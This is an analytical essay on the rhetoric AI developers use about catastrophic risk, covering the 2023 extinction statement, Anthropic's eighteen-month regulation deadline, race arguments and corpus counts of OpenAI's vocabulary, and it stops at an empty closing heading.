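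Writers can choose a historical analogy more for its familiarity than for its accuracy. In *The Language of Fear*, the linguist Piotr Cap (2017) compares two analogies for cyberattacks. Major newspapers mentioned an "electronic Pearl Harbor" 205 times between 1994 and 2014 but an "electronic Waterloo" only 85 times. Analysts at a Washington research centre had argued that Waterloo was the better analogy, because the greater danger was a long, carefully planned campaign rather than a single surprise attack.

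Numerical probabilities, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, sound like the result of a calculation. Barkett criticises Amodei's 2024 essay on these grounds. The essay suggested that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold and perhaps a thousandfold, and Barkett calls the figure a "rhetorical anchor" because the range is so wide and has no model behind it. Those numbers concerned benefits, but the objection applies equally to probabilities of extinction if the speaker doesn't explain where they come from. Still, numbers can reveal disagreement, since two people who agree that there is "a real risk" may have 1 per cent and 50 per cent in mind.

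Metaphors let speakers introduce assumptions without having to defend them. In January, Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and his essay's title compares it to adolescence. The metaphor is more reassuring than the essay's warnings about AI, because nearly all adolescents survive. It also implies that people can't decide against the technology, because adolescents can't choose not to grow up. But Amodei took the image from a science-fiction scene about what humans would ask aliens, and he still called for a slowdown in September. A metaphor may show how a speaker was thinking at the time without committing him to everything it implies.

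A speaker can also slide from "if this happens" to "when this happens". In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described this shift in debates about nanotechnology. He objected to sentences that open with a merely possible technology and end with a consequence that demands immediate attention, as though the technology were certain to arrive. One of his examples begins with the reasonable claim that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The foreshortened version skips the question of whether research can conquer ageing and treats anyone who doubts that it can as already complicit in murder.

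Anthropic's post on regulation shows a trace of this when it moves within one sentence from "risks that could become serious in the near future" to "when the real dangers will arrive". Nordmann accepts some conditionals about the future, such as the statement that the Netherlands will be submerged within decades if current warming continues, because they prompt people to ask whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it. By that standard, the post as a whole does better than the sentence quoted above, since it gives test results as evidence that risks are growing and describes a company policy with an explicit "if-then" structure, under which stricter safeguards apply only when models become capable enough to need them.

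### Proximization

Cap's main contribution is proximization theory, which describes how such markers work together. Proximization means presenting a distant threat as coming closer in space, time or values, so that action now seems justified. Cap pictures a discourse as a space with the speaker and audience at the centre and the threat at the edge, and studies how speakers make the threat seem to move inwards. In spatial proximization, speakers present the threat as physically approaching. In temporal proximization, they present it as imminent and the moment as historic, often by likening it to a past disaster. In axiological proximization, they present hostile values as threatening to turn into physical harm.

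For spatial proximization, Cap's theory specifies which words to count: nouns for the home group and for outsiders, verbs for the outsiders' approach, verbs for what they do on arrival ("destroy"), nouns for the harm expected ("threat", "danger") and nouns for its result ("catastrophe", "tragedy"). He derived the vocabulary from 402 US presidential texts on terrorism, totalling about 600,000 words.

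Cap's central case is the Iraq war. In February 2003, three weeks before the invasion, George W. Bush called Saddam Hussein and his weapons "a direct threat to our people". By November it was clear that no such weapons existed, and Bush spoke mostly of freedom and dictatorship, and of "programs" for weapons instead of the weapons themselves. Cap interprets this as a switch from spatial to axiological proximization, which allowed Bush to keep the policy after its first justification had failed. One could test for the same switch among AI developers by checking whether speakers who still want the same laws talk more about values after a predicted physical danger fails to appear.

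The outsider is harder to identify when AI developers speak. Bush described a distant threat controlled by other people, but AI developers warn about something they are building themselves. The outsider could be the AI, the criminals who misuse it, a rival company or an authoritarian government. Cap had similar trouble with climate change, where the outsider might be the weather or the politicians who ignore the problem.

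The opening of Amodei's June essay illustrates the difficulty. Two of Tolkien's hobbits try to persuade Treebeard "to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down". This is a very clear case of spatial proximization, because an invader is already destroying a home. The story also casts Amodei as one of the hobbits raising the alarm, although Anthropic is one of the companies responsible for the AI that he describes in the next paragraph as "advancing at a lightning pace". But Amodei says he uses the story to show the difference in speed between hobbits and trees, and many readers will take only that from it. Later in the essay, he calls for democracies to form a coalition and reject "AI-powered tyranny", which is axiological proximization with authoritarian governments as the outsider.

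Almost any frightening text will fit proximization theory. Cap counts "within seconds" as temporal proximization because it makes an attack fast, and "one day" because it leaves the date uncertain. He also argues that "could" brings a threat closer, since the audience never learns when to expect it. Camila Molina Avila, who studied OpenAI's statements, reads words of possibility as vagueness that helps a company avoid commitments. If one analyst treats "could" as scaremongering and another treats it as evasion, a developer can't choose a wording that would count in its favour.

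Cap also assumes from the start that creating fear is central to modern public discourse and serves to justify policies. He accepts that this can serve good ends, as in the "war on cancer". A hurricane warning would rightly score highly on his markers for space and time, because hurricanes do approach. The theory can therefore describe how a warning makes danger feel near, but judging whether it is near requires other evidence.

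### Five questions, and a dissertation about OpenAI

Ruth Wodak's discourse-historical approach is a branch of critical discourse analysis (CDA) that interprets a text together with its historical background. It began in the 1990s as a way to study implicit discrimination. Its five questions cover more than threats, so they help analysts notice what else a warning does. Here are the questions, with answers for OpenAI's passage on superintelligence.

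| Question | OpenAI's passage |
|---|---|
| Naming: what does the text call people, things and events? | "Superintelligence", which "humanity" invents. OpenAI does not appear. |
| Attributing: what qualities does it give them? | The technology is the "most impactful" ever and has "vast power". |
| Arguing: what arguments does it use? | The power that could solve the world's problems could also be very dangerous. |
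| Perspective: from whose point of view? | Humanity's, since the technology "could help us". |
| Intensifying or softening: how strongly does it put things? | "Will" and "most" intensify. "Could", which occurs three times, softens. |

*Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, Molina Avila's (2025) master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, applied this approach to OpenAI. She wanted to know how far talk of existential threats obscures the harm AI already does. She analysed Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, two video interviews, and the safety pages of OpenAI's website as of June 2024. She gives the period as May 2023 to June 2024, although the ABC News interview dates from March 2023.

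Her main finding is that OpenAI pairs catastrophe with benefit, and her first example is the passage on superintelligence. She argues that the pairing makes advanced AI seem essential to progress, so that critics appear to oppose innovation, and that it presents OpenAI as the responsible party because OpenAI points out the danger. She adds that it evokes science fiction and leaves out bias, disinformation and exploited workers. Two other themes support this. OpenAI spreads responsibility across society, as when Altman told the senators that companies bear a lot of it "but tool users do as well", and it treats technological progress as one long, unstoppable revolution.

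OpenAI and Anthropic both pair AI's benefits with its risks. Anthropic's post on regulation, for example, begins with new medical treatments and then turns to "significant risks". A plain explanation for the pairing is that a technology powerful enough to cure diseases may also be powerful enough to help people spread them. The order of benefits and risks affects the impression readers get. In the essay Barkett studied, Altman concedes that AI "will not be an entirely positive story" and immediately turns to the "tremendous" upside. Barkett writes that acknowledgements like this make each risk "a speed bump rather than a stop sign". OpenAI's passage on superintelligence instead moves from benefits to risks and ends with the words "human extinction". An analysis that records only that both benefits and risks are present will miss this important difference.

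Molina Avila has less support for her claim that talk of the future crowds out the present. Her table of codes has 54 references to future AI scenarios and 56 to inevitability, but no code for present harms, so she cannot compare attention to the future with attention to the present. She found both interviews by searching YouTube for "OpenAI on risks", which favours material about danger. Even so, she recorded 32 references to positive qualities of AI and 17 to negative ones. Some of her quotations concern the present or near future. Altman told the senators that he thought GPT-4 would "entirely automate away some jobs", and OpenAI wrote that it wanted to move discussion of risk "beyond hypothetical scenarios to concrete measurements". She takes the second remark as a further sign of a focus on the future. That is partly right, since the measurements are meant to help forecast risks, but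 OpenAI is also asking for the kind of evidence that critics of speculation usually want.

She also bases part of her argument about shared responsibility on a senator's joke that companies were asking Congress to "Stop me before I innovate again". The joke is evidence of how OpenAI came across to him, not of how OpenAI speaks.

Molina Avila also acknowledges that different analysts could draw different conclusions from the same material, and she declares a feminist standpoint and a critical purpose. The dissertation covers one company and a few texts, which she chose because they were rich in relevant material. It shows in detail how OpenAI paired promise and danger in those texts, but it can't establish how common that pairing is among developers.

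### The 22-word extinction statement

The May 2023 statement is a good test for all these tools because it is only one sentence long. Its grammatical subject is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". "Mitigating" has no agent, so who would do it is left unspecified. "The risk" presupposes that a risk exists, and "from AI" identifies its source as a technology rather than the people who make it. "Should be a global priority" expresses an obligation without assigning it to anyone. "Should" concerns what people ought to do and not how likely extinction is, so people who put the chance at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could both sign the statement.

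The rest of the sentence places AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The word "other" classes AI as a societal-scale risk already. This comparison and the word "extinction" convey severity. But the statement includes no date, probability or responsible actor, and its only remedy is to give the matter priority. In Cap's terms, it has a noun that anticipates the harm ("risk") and one for the result ("extinction"), but no verb that brings the threat closer. People have also lived with the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war for decades. Explicit urgency is therefore weak, although a reader may well feel that anything comparable to nuclear war is urgent.

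The text around the sentence was somewhat stronger. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signers had agreed that AI belongs on the same list of priorities as nuclear war, whereas the headline puts the two risks on the same scale and leaves out pandemics. The release also quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the first atomic bombs. Yet it still attributes the danger to "future" systems. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place", which is how people argue for acting on something that may still be some way off.

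The statement also had a preamble, which referred to "important and urgent risks from AI", according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Here "urgent" described a broad range of risks, not extinction in particular. According to the preamble, people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might help. This accounts for most of the omissions, because hundreds of people were to sign the same sentence and they disagreed about dates, probabilities and remedies.

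### Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline

Unlike the extinction statement, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024) set a date. The text on the company's website reads: "Governments should urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months." This sentence gives an actor, an obligation and a deadline, which fell at the end of April 2026. The next sentence says that the "window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". This is a scarcity claim, a statement that something (here time) is running short, and it does not identify anyone as closing the window.

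Wodak's questions also apply to Anthropic's naming, argument and perspective. Anthropic contrasts "judicious" and "surgical" rules with the "knee-jerk regulation" that might follow a delay. It mainly argues that governments will regulate anyway, so they should do it carefully before an emergency. The company speaks as an insider: "Inside AI companies, we see continued progress on as-yet undisclosed systems and results." Readers cannot check this claim, but Anthropic also cites public tests. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the best score it lists rose from 1.96 per cent in October 2023 to 49 per cent a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, a science exam, scores rose from 38.8 to 77.3 per cent, close to the 81.2 per cent that human experts scored.

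The post also contains softeners. Anthropic writes that the help a leading model gives someone seeking chemical or biological weapons, beyond what existing software and the internet provide, is "still relatively small", though "growing rapidly". Barkett suggests testing such concessions by whether they narrow what the speaker goes on to claim. This one does to some extent, because Anthropic asks for safeguards that tighten as models become more capable, not for severe restrictions at once.

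Temporal proximization is strong throughout. Anthropic recalls its warning, made about a year earlier, that models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and weapons "within 2-3 years", and adds that "we are now substantially closer to such risks". This wording has "we" moving towards the threat, whereas in Cap's model the threat moves towards the home group. The change fits Anthropic's position as a company that is helping to build the threat.

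The earlier warning also makes the eighteen-month deadline look less arbitrary. Two to three years from late 2023 is late 2025 to late 2026, and eighteen months from October 2024 ends in the middle of that period. Anthropic does not explain how it chose the deadline, but if it believed its own forecast, it had good reason to want laws in place by about then. Near the end of the post, Anthropic gives a shorter period, calling it "critical over the next year" that policymakers and others work out a framework. The year may be for designing the rules and the eighteen months for enacting them, but Anthropic does not say so.

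By the time the deadline passed, some governments had acted. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to be transparent about safety. Anthropic had also supported a federal standard, but Congress had not adopted one. TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported in June that Congress was negotiating a deal to override state AI laws in return for legislation on online safety. In 2024 Anthropic had called federal law the ideal and state law a "backstop". It got state laws rather than a federal one, and they mainly addressed the first of its three requests, transparency.

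Anthropic set a deadline for governments to take action but never defined what would count as action, so it is hard to say whether they met it. In June, Amodei said that early steps by policymakers were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress, and that "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how dangerous AI could be for cybersecurity. He asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block unsafe models.

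In the last part of the June essay, he wrote about "a unique window of opportunity", created by public concern and politicians who were unusually willing to listen. He did not write that the window of 2024 had closed. In 2024 the word meant the time left before the dangers arrived, while in 2026 it meant a favourable political mood. Counting the word "window" would treat both uses as the same marker, although the first window could close while the second was opening.

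## Scarce time, rivals and the case for building first

Developers warn that time is short, that their country may lose its technological lead, and that few companies will handle powerful AI responsibly. These are all claims about scarcity, and they easily blend into general alarm, but they support different conclusions, some of which conflict.

### What is running short

Scarce time is the simplest case. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that legislators should start now because Congress can take several years to act, and he expected powerful AI sooner than that. This isn't a reason for developers to build faster, since they could just as well give legislators time by slowing down, which Amodei proposed in September.

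The argument from a scarce lead needs more premises. AI must confer decisive power, a rival must be close enough to catch up, and losing to that rival must be worse than the accidents that hurrying may cause. Amodei supplies the first premise in his June essay, where he writes that a nation with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. For the second, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January essay, in which he named China as the country most likely to overtake the US. He also wrote there that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". This shows how bad he thinks losing would be, but the third premise also requires comparing that loss with the risks of haste.

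OpenAI made a similar argument about money in January 2025. Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025), in *The Power of Inevitability*, quote its estimate that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to go into AI projects. OpenAI warned that if the US did not attract the money, it would go to projects backed by China and strengthen the Communist Party's influence, an argument that does not depend on AI being dangerous.

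Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a year or two would leave the US time for safety work, whereas a lead of a month or two would not. On this view, the US should hurry now to build a lead large enough that it can slow down later.

The claim that few developers are trustworthy supports a narrower conclusion, that a particular company should be among the leaders. *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (Stanusch and Rogers, 2026) studies posts on LinkedIn and X about OpenAI's firing and rehiring of Altman in November 2023. It uses the word "preclusion" for the industry's tactic of absorbing criticism by casting itself as best placed to solve the problem. Anthropic's version is more modest, since the company claims only that others would be worse. In the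 January essay, Amodei even called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments.

### Building it because others will

Anthropic relies on this comparison to explain why it builds something it considers dangerous. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, calls this position "a calculated bet". Anthropic believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) has a longer version of the argument. OpenAI's closest text is *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Their first reason for building is that AI will make the world much better, and their second is that it would be difficult to stop.

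Neither company sets out its reasoning as a list of premises. A complete argument would need roughly these six:

| Premise | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The technology could cause a catastrophe. | Stated | Stated |
| Others will build it even if this company does not. | Supposed, with an "if" | Stated, with reasons |
| Safety work requires the most advanced models. | Stated, with reasons | Stated elsewhere: it must be "on the cutting edge" to be effective |
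| This company is more careful than those who would take its place. | Presupposed in the phrase "safety-focused labs" | Presupposed, if the "we" in "we have to get it right" means OpenAI |
| Its safety work reduces the danger by more than its participation adds. | Discussed as a trade-off, but not shown | Not addressed |
| It could not do more good in another way, such as campaigning for everyone to stop. | Presupposed | Partly argued, since stopping everyone would be hard |

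Anthropic gives most attention to the argument that safety research needs advanced models. It argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that convincing evidence of danger would also have to come from such models. These are claims about research, so other researchers can dispute them without guessing at anyone's motives.

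The trade-off is harder, because a careful company can be right about the danger, its rivals and its own greater care, and still increase the risk by joining the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the company stays out. If it joins, its safety research lowers that chance by 3 percentage points, but its competitors hurry to keep up, which raises it by 4. The chance of catastrophe is then 21 per cent.

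Anthropic acknowledged this problem in 2023, writing that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but put safety research ahead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is evidence of restraint, but a release standard that depends on what competitors have already released becomes looser as they speed up.

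The case for building first also depends on the more careful company staying careful. Quartz summarised Amodei's January essay as saying that the prize is too tempting for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it down. If so, Anthropic can't be trusted to do so either.

### Two meanings of "regardless"

The phrase "coming regardless" can mean regardless of what Anthropic does, or regardless of what anyone does. If the first, weaker claim is true, Anthropic would not stop AI by quitting alone. But the company could also press for everyone to stop, and only the stronger claim implies that this would fail. A reader who has accepted the weaker claim can easily end up believing the stronger one.

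Anthropic's "if" leaves open whether transformative AI will arrive, but just before it the company describes its mission as ensuring that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Linguists test for a presupposition by negating a sentence and checking what it still implies. If one says that Anthropic's mission is *not* to ensure that the world safely makes the transition, the sentence still seems to imply that the transition is coming. Readers therefore see the arrival of transformative AI treated as a given before they reach the "if".

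The 2023 post is less fatalistic. Anthropic says there that progress might slow or halt, and that its whole picture of rapid progress may be "completely wrongheaded". It also describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In that case it would sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI, which makes sense only if they can prevent it. Anthropic bases its forecast of rapid progress on the exponential growth in computing power used for training. Companies such as Anthropic buy that computing power, so the forecast is partly about what Anthropic and its competitors will choose to do.

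OpenAI gives four reasons why superintelligence would be hard to stop: the benefits are tremendous, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more groups are building it, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Readers can check the claims about cost and the number of groups, and they can debate the benefits. The fourth reason more or less restates the conclusion. OpenAI says that stopping superintelligence would require something like "a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work.

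Yet in the same post OpenAI suggests that developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, backed by an international inspectorate. It thinks tracking computing power and energy use could do much to make such oversight practical. If inspectors could enforce a low rate, it isn't obvious why enforcing a rate of zero would need so much more surveillance. Perhaps developers who still expect some benefit have less reason to cheat, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

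Nieborg and colleagues studied OpenAI's talk of inevitability in a short paper for the Association of Internet Researchers. They examined 44 texts and concluded that OpenAI's leaders want the company to be both creator and gatekeeper of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They argue that OpenAI draws on fears of a new cold war with China and of superintelligence, and defines these threats so that its plans look like the remedy. They quote the passage on surveillance but not the proposal to limit growth, and that proposal complicates their account.

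They also object that a claim of inevitability requires knowing all the possible choices and courses of action, which nobody can do. This is a good argument against certainty, but someone who thinks a worldwide halt is only unlikely can drop the word "inevitable" and keep most of the argument for building first.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the "veneer of inevitability" gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Claims of inevitability alone do encourage people to sit back, but OpenAI's remark about the $175 billion has the opposite effect because it leaves open which country will win. People who think AI is certain to come, but are unsure who will control it, have a reason to hurry.

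Barkett finds inevitability in both of the 2024 essays he analysed, but his evidence is stronger for Altman's. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and then describes "the path to the Intelligence Age", as if the destination were already set. The passage Barkett quotes from Amodei, about where humanity "was already headed", concerns democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei qualifies it with "if not inevitably". Amodei's phrase "turbulent and inevitable", from January 2026, is much clearer evidence.

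### What makes something a security issue

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) set out the theory in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. A speaker makes a securitizing move by telling an audience that something valuable, such as a nation or humanity, faces a threat to its existence, and asking for measures that go beyond normal politics. The attempt succeeds when the audience accepts those measures as legitimate. Neither success nor failure shows whether the threat is real.

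Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, relies on J. L. Austin's distinction between what people do *in* saying something, such as warning or promising, and what they bring about *by* saying it, such as fear. Social conventions determine what counts as a warning, so an analyst can identify one from the words and their circumstances, but finding out whether it frightened anybody requires studying the audience. Vuori adds that even a failed attempt changes the situation, because speaking of security can alter the duties of those involved. A chief executive who tells legislators that AI may threaten humanity arguably takes on a duty to act as if that were true.

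Some alarming texts ask for fairly ordinary rules. Amodei warned of an extraordinary danger, but in June he mainly asked for tests and blocking powers like those of aviation regulators. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals already follow reporting rules of this kind under normal politics. Amodei left "more aggressive regulatory measures" for later.

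### Protecting humanity or protecting a nation

Policies also depend on whom the speaker wants to protect. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, studied why states so often fail to act against dangers to all humankind. His dissertation abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, distinguishes "humanity securitization", which presents a technology as a threat to everyone, from "national securitization", which presents one nation as a threat to another. Sears examined attempts to control atomic energy internationally (1942–46), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI since 2014. He argued that joint action fails when great powers think in national terms, because they fear "the Other" more than the shared danger.

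The two ways of thinking call for opposite policies, even among people who agree completely about how powerful AI will be, because they give rivals opposite roles. If superintelligence endangers everyone, the US needs China as a partner, and both countries should slow down, share information about accidents and let inspectors in. If the danger is that China gets superintelligence first, the US should speed up, keep its methods secret and deny China chips. People who hold this second view see inspectors as spies rather than as a safeguard.

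The policies do sometimes coincide. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes developers protect their models from theft by China, which also keeps those models from terrorists. They note that states gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated the convention. Speaking for humanity also has problems, since humanity has elected nobody to represent it. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears's earlier work, ask in their subtitle whether such a policy means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power".

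Amodei's June essay contains both ways of thinking. The coalition of democracies he proposes would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and be able to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. But he also wants countries to coordinate on biological risks and loss of control, and hopes the whole world will eventually join.

Aschenbrenner's essay puts much more emphasis on the nation. A critic applying Sears's distinction counted 31 mentions of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly referred to AI's risk to humanity. The critic argued that the essay helps to create the race it describes and that its reasoning is circular: Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause as "clearly not the way", concludes that the US must treat AI as a security matter, then uses national security as a reason not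 to pause. The critic also feared that a rival might attack first if it expected superintelligence to make its nuclear deterrent useless.

Some readers replied that Aschenbrenner's emphasis follows from his sincere beliefs that China is the greater danger and that researchers can solve alignment if the US has enough of a lead. Others said that political opposition had blocked other safety measures, so people worried about AI had few allies left except national security officials. One reader pointed out that the critic had called national securitization harmful by definition, and the critic conceded that the wording was poor. Another thought Aschenbrenner was wrong to call his conclusion inevitable, but saw no proof that cooperation would work better. The word counts support the critic's description of the essay, but they don't show whether China would honour an agreement.

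### Which studies contain developers' own words

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 texts, or "speech acts", from the US: government documents, statements by technical organisations and experts, and coverage by CNN and the New York Times. They found two "grammars". In the threat grammar, a speaker identifies an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. In the risk grammar, a speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm, often without an enemy, and recommends precautions and regulation.

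Two documents show the contrast. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.32 per cent of the coded passages concerned regulation and 1.60 per cent concerned militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentioned China 696 times, 3.34 per cent concerned regulation and 10.67 per cent concerned militarization. These percentages are more informative than the totals for the whole corpus. "Security" was the most common code overall, but the researchers had selected government documents for their discussion of security and related risks.

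The study classifies the 2023 extinction statement under the threat grammar, which is doubtful because the signers spoke of a "risk" and identified no enemy. It puts a 2024 statement by scientists meeting in Beijing under the risk grammar, although the scientists warned of existential risks "within our lifetimes". By the study's own definitions, one could argue for swapping the two labels.

The study also offers little evidence of how developers speak. Its closest examples are the extinction statement, which developers only signed, and Aschenbrenner's essay, which he published after leaving OpenAI. The AoIR study includes OpenAI's own words, from blog posts, testimony to Congress, leaked emails and Altman's interviews, but it combines them with long articles from The Atlantic, The New Yorker and Wired. A sense of inevitability in the whole set could therefore come partly from the journalists.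 Barkett's material is entirely the work of developers, but it consists of only two essays.

### When the race is real

The developers' best reply to all this is that a race can be real, and that describing one is different from creating it. If Chinese companies are close behind, an executive who says so is telling listeners something they ought to know, even if saying it also suits the executive's company. An analyst can't tell from the wording whether the claim is true, because that depends on chips, spending and the performance of models.

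But claims about races need checking, because governments have misjudged races before. During the Cold War, many American officials wrongly believed there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The Manhattan Project, which began because of fears that Germany would build an atomic bomb, continued after it was clear that Germany would not have one.

Developers also contribute to the race they describe. Each company can truthfully say that the others would continue without it, but it is itself one of "the others" to its rivals. These statements can all be true without the race being unstoppable, because the companies might all stop if each could verify that the others had.

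An analyst should therefore record both whether a speaker mentions the race and what the speaker wants done about it. OpenAI suggested a common speed limit in 2023, but in the January 2025 passage on investment it wanted the US to win. In June 2026 Amodei wanted democracies to outcompete their adversaries, and by September he was proposing a joint slowdown and coordination with China. When Anthropic then delayed its next model without waiting for its competitors to do the same, it presumably believed that losing a little of its lead was acceptable.

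## Counting risk language

Analysts count words across a whole corpus to measure how often Dario Amodei writes sentences that make a danger feel near, whether he writes more of them than he did in 2024, and whether Sam Altman writes fewer. Close reading can show how such a sentence creates that effect, but not how common these sentences are. Counting also guards against selective memory, since readers remember a line about extinction better than forty paragraphs about medicine.

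Software can count words in seconds, but the analyst first has to decide which words to include, whether to count "extinct" together with "extinction", and whether to report totals or rates. An essay of 20,000 words that mentions extinction ten times has a higher total than a 500-word post that mentions it twice, but its rate is 0.5 per thousand words and the post's is 4. The analyst also has to choose texts for comparison, because nobody can tell whether 0.5 per thousand is a lot without knowing how often other people use the word.

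### Thirty extinctions against ten

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst has 100,000 words by AI developers and 100,000 words by academics who worry about AI. "Extinction" appears 30 times in the first corpus and 10 times in the second. Corpus linguists often use a log-likelihood test to judge whether such a difference could be chance. If both groups used the word equally often, the 40 mentions would split evenly, so the expected number in each corpus is 20. UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, from a research centre at Lancaster University, applies this formula, where a and b are the observed counts and E₁ and E₂ the expected ones:

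G² = 2 × (a × ln(a/E₁) + b × ln(b/E₂))

Here that gives 2 × (30 × ln(30/20) + 10 × ln(10/20)), or about 10.5. Chance alone would produce a value above 6.63 less than 1 per cent of the time, so the difference looks convincing.

G² depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of text. If both corpora were twice as long and the rates stayed the same, G² would double to about 21, although developers would still use the word three times as often. UCREL notes that corpus linguists increasingly report effect sizes, such as that ratio of three, alongside significance. Its calculator also gives an approximate Bayes factor, which is stricter with large corpora because it subtracts the natural logarithm of the total number of words from G². In the example the result is about −1.7, which is very slight evidence that there is no difference.

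Now suppose that 25 of the developers' 30 mentions come from a single essay of 10,000 words. The rest of their corpus has 5 mentions in 90,000 words, or 0.06 per thousand, below the academics' 0.1. Without the essay, G² falls to 1.2 and the difference reverses direction. The original result was misleading because the test treats every mention as separate evidence, but someone who writes "extinction" once is likely to write it again a paragraph later. Paquot and Bestgen make this criticism of log-likelihood in *Distinctive words in academic writing*, because it uses total frequencies and cannot account for variation within a corpus.

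Researchers can guard against one long essay skewing their results by also reporting dispersion, which is how evenly a word is spread across documents. The simplest measure is the share of documents that contain the word. The analyst can keep the essay in the sample, since it may have been widely read. But the finding would then be that one executive wrote an essay about extinction, not that developers mention extinction three times as often as academics. Amodei's long essays make this a real danger for any study of Anthropic.

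### "Safety" and "risk" at OpenAI

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, traced one developer's vocabulary over almost ten years. They collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, along with 180 research publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" count together. These are some of their totals for the website articles:

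| Word | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

OpenAI used "ethics" only twice in 2019 and never more than seven times in a year, while its use of "safe" and "risk" rose steeply after 2022 and was highest in 2024. These are raw totals, not adjusted for how much OpenAI published each year, so the increases could reflect more publishing. But "alignment" fell from 57 to 40 between 2022 and 2024, which more publishing alone would be unlikely to cause. OpenAI's emphasis probably shifted, though the totals can't show by how much.

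The 2024 peak is less certain for "risk" than for "safe". The 2025 data cover only six or seven months. At the same pace, a full year would have had between 340 and 400 mentions of "risk", compared with 386 in 2024, and between 550 and 645 mentions of "safe", compared with 687. In the research publications, the visible spikes for both words were in 2019 and 2023.

Wilfley and colleagues focused mainly on the near absence of "ethics", which occurs in 16 of the 424 articles and 31 of the 180 publications. They conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, and they see significant "ethics washing", the use of ethical language for reputation without binding commitments. The count supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a company that rarely uses the word "ethics" is at least not using that word to improve its reputation.

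Their most useful finding for anyone who counts words is that OpenAI's main use of "policy" changed. In 2017 OpenAI mostly used the word in its technical sense from reinforcement learning, the training of systems by trial and error, where a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action. By 2024 it was more often writing about usage policies and policy proposals. The similar totals, 143 mentions in 2017 and 122 in 2024, therefore don't show a steady interest in government. The total for "safe" in 2019 has a similar problem, because OpenAI released a set of training environments called Safety Gym that year.

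The word "risk" is also a poor measure of existential risk. OpenAI can use it for fraud, a privacy breach, biased output, a bioweapon or human extinction, and each use adds one to the total. A count of "risk" also misses warnings that don't contain the word, such as OpenAI's sentence about "the disempowerment of humanity". The 386 mentions in 2024 therefore don't measure how often OpenAI raised the possibility of catastrophe.

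To find out, an analyst would have to read the sentences, or at least a random sample of them. If 8 of 100 sentences sampled from the 386 concerned extinction or a comparable disaster, the best estimate for the year would be about 31 mentions, with a plausible range of roughly 15 to 55. The analyst would need a fresh sample for each year, because the mix of meanings may change, as it did for "policy".

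### Scoring 14 texts by executives and investors

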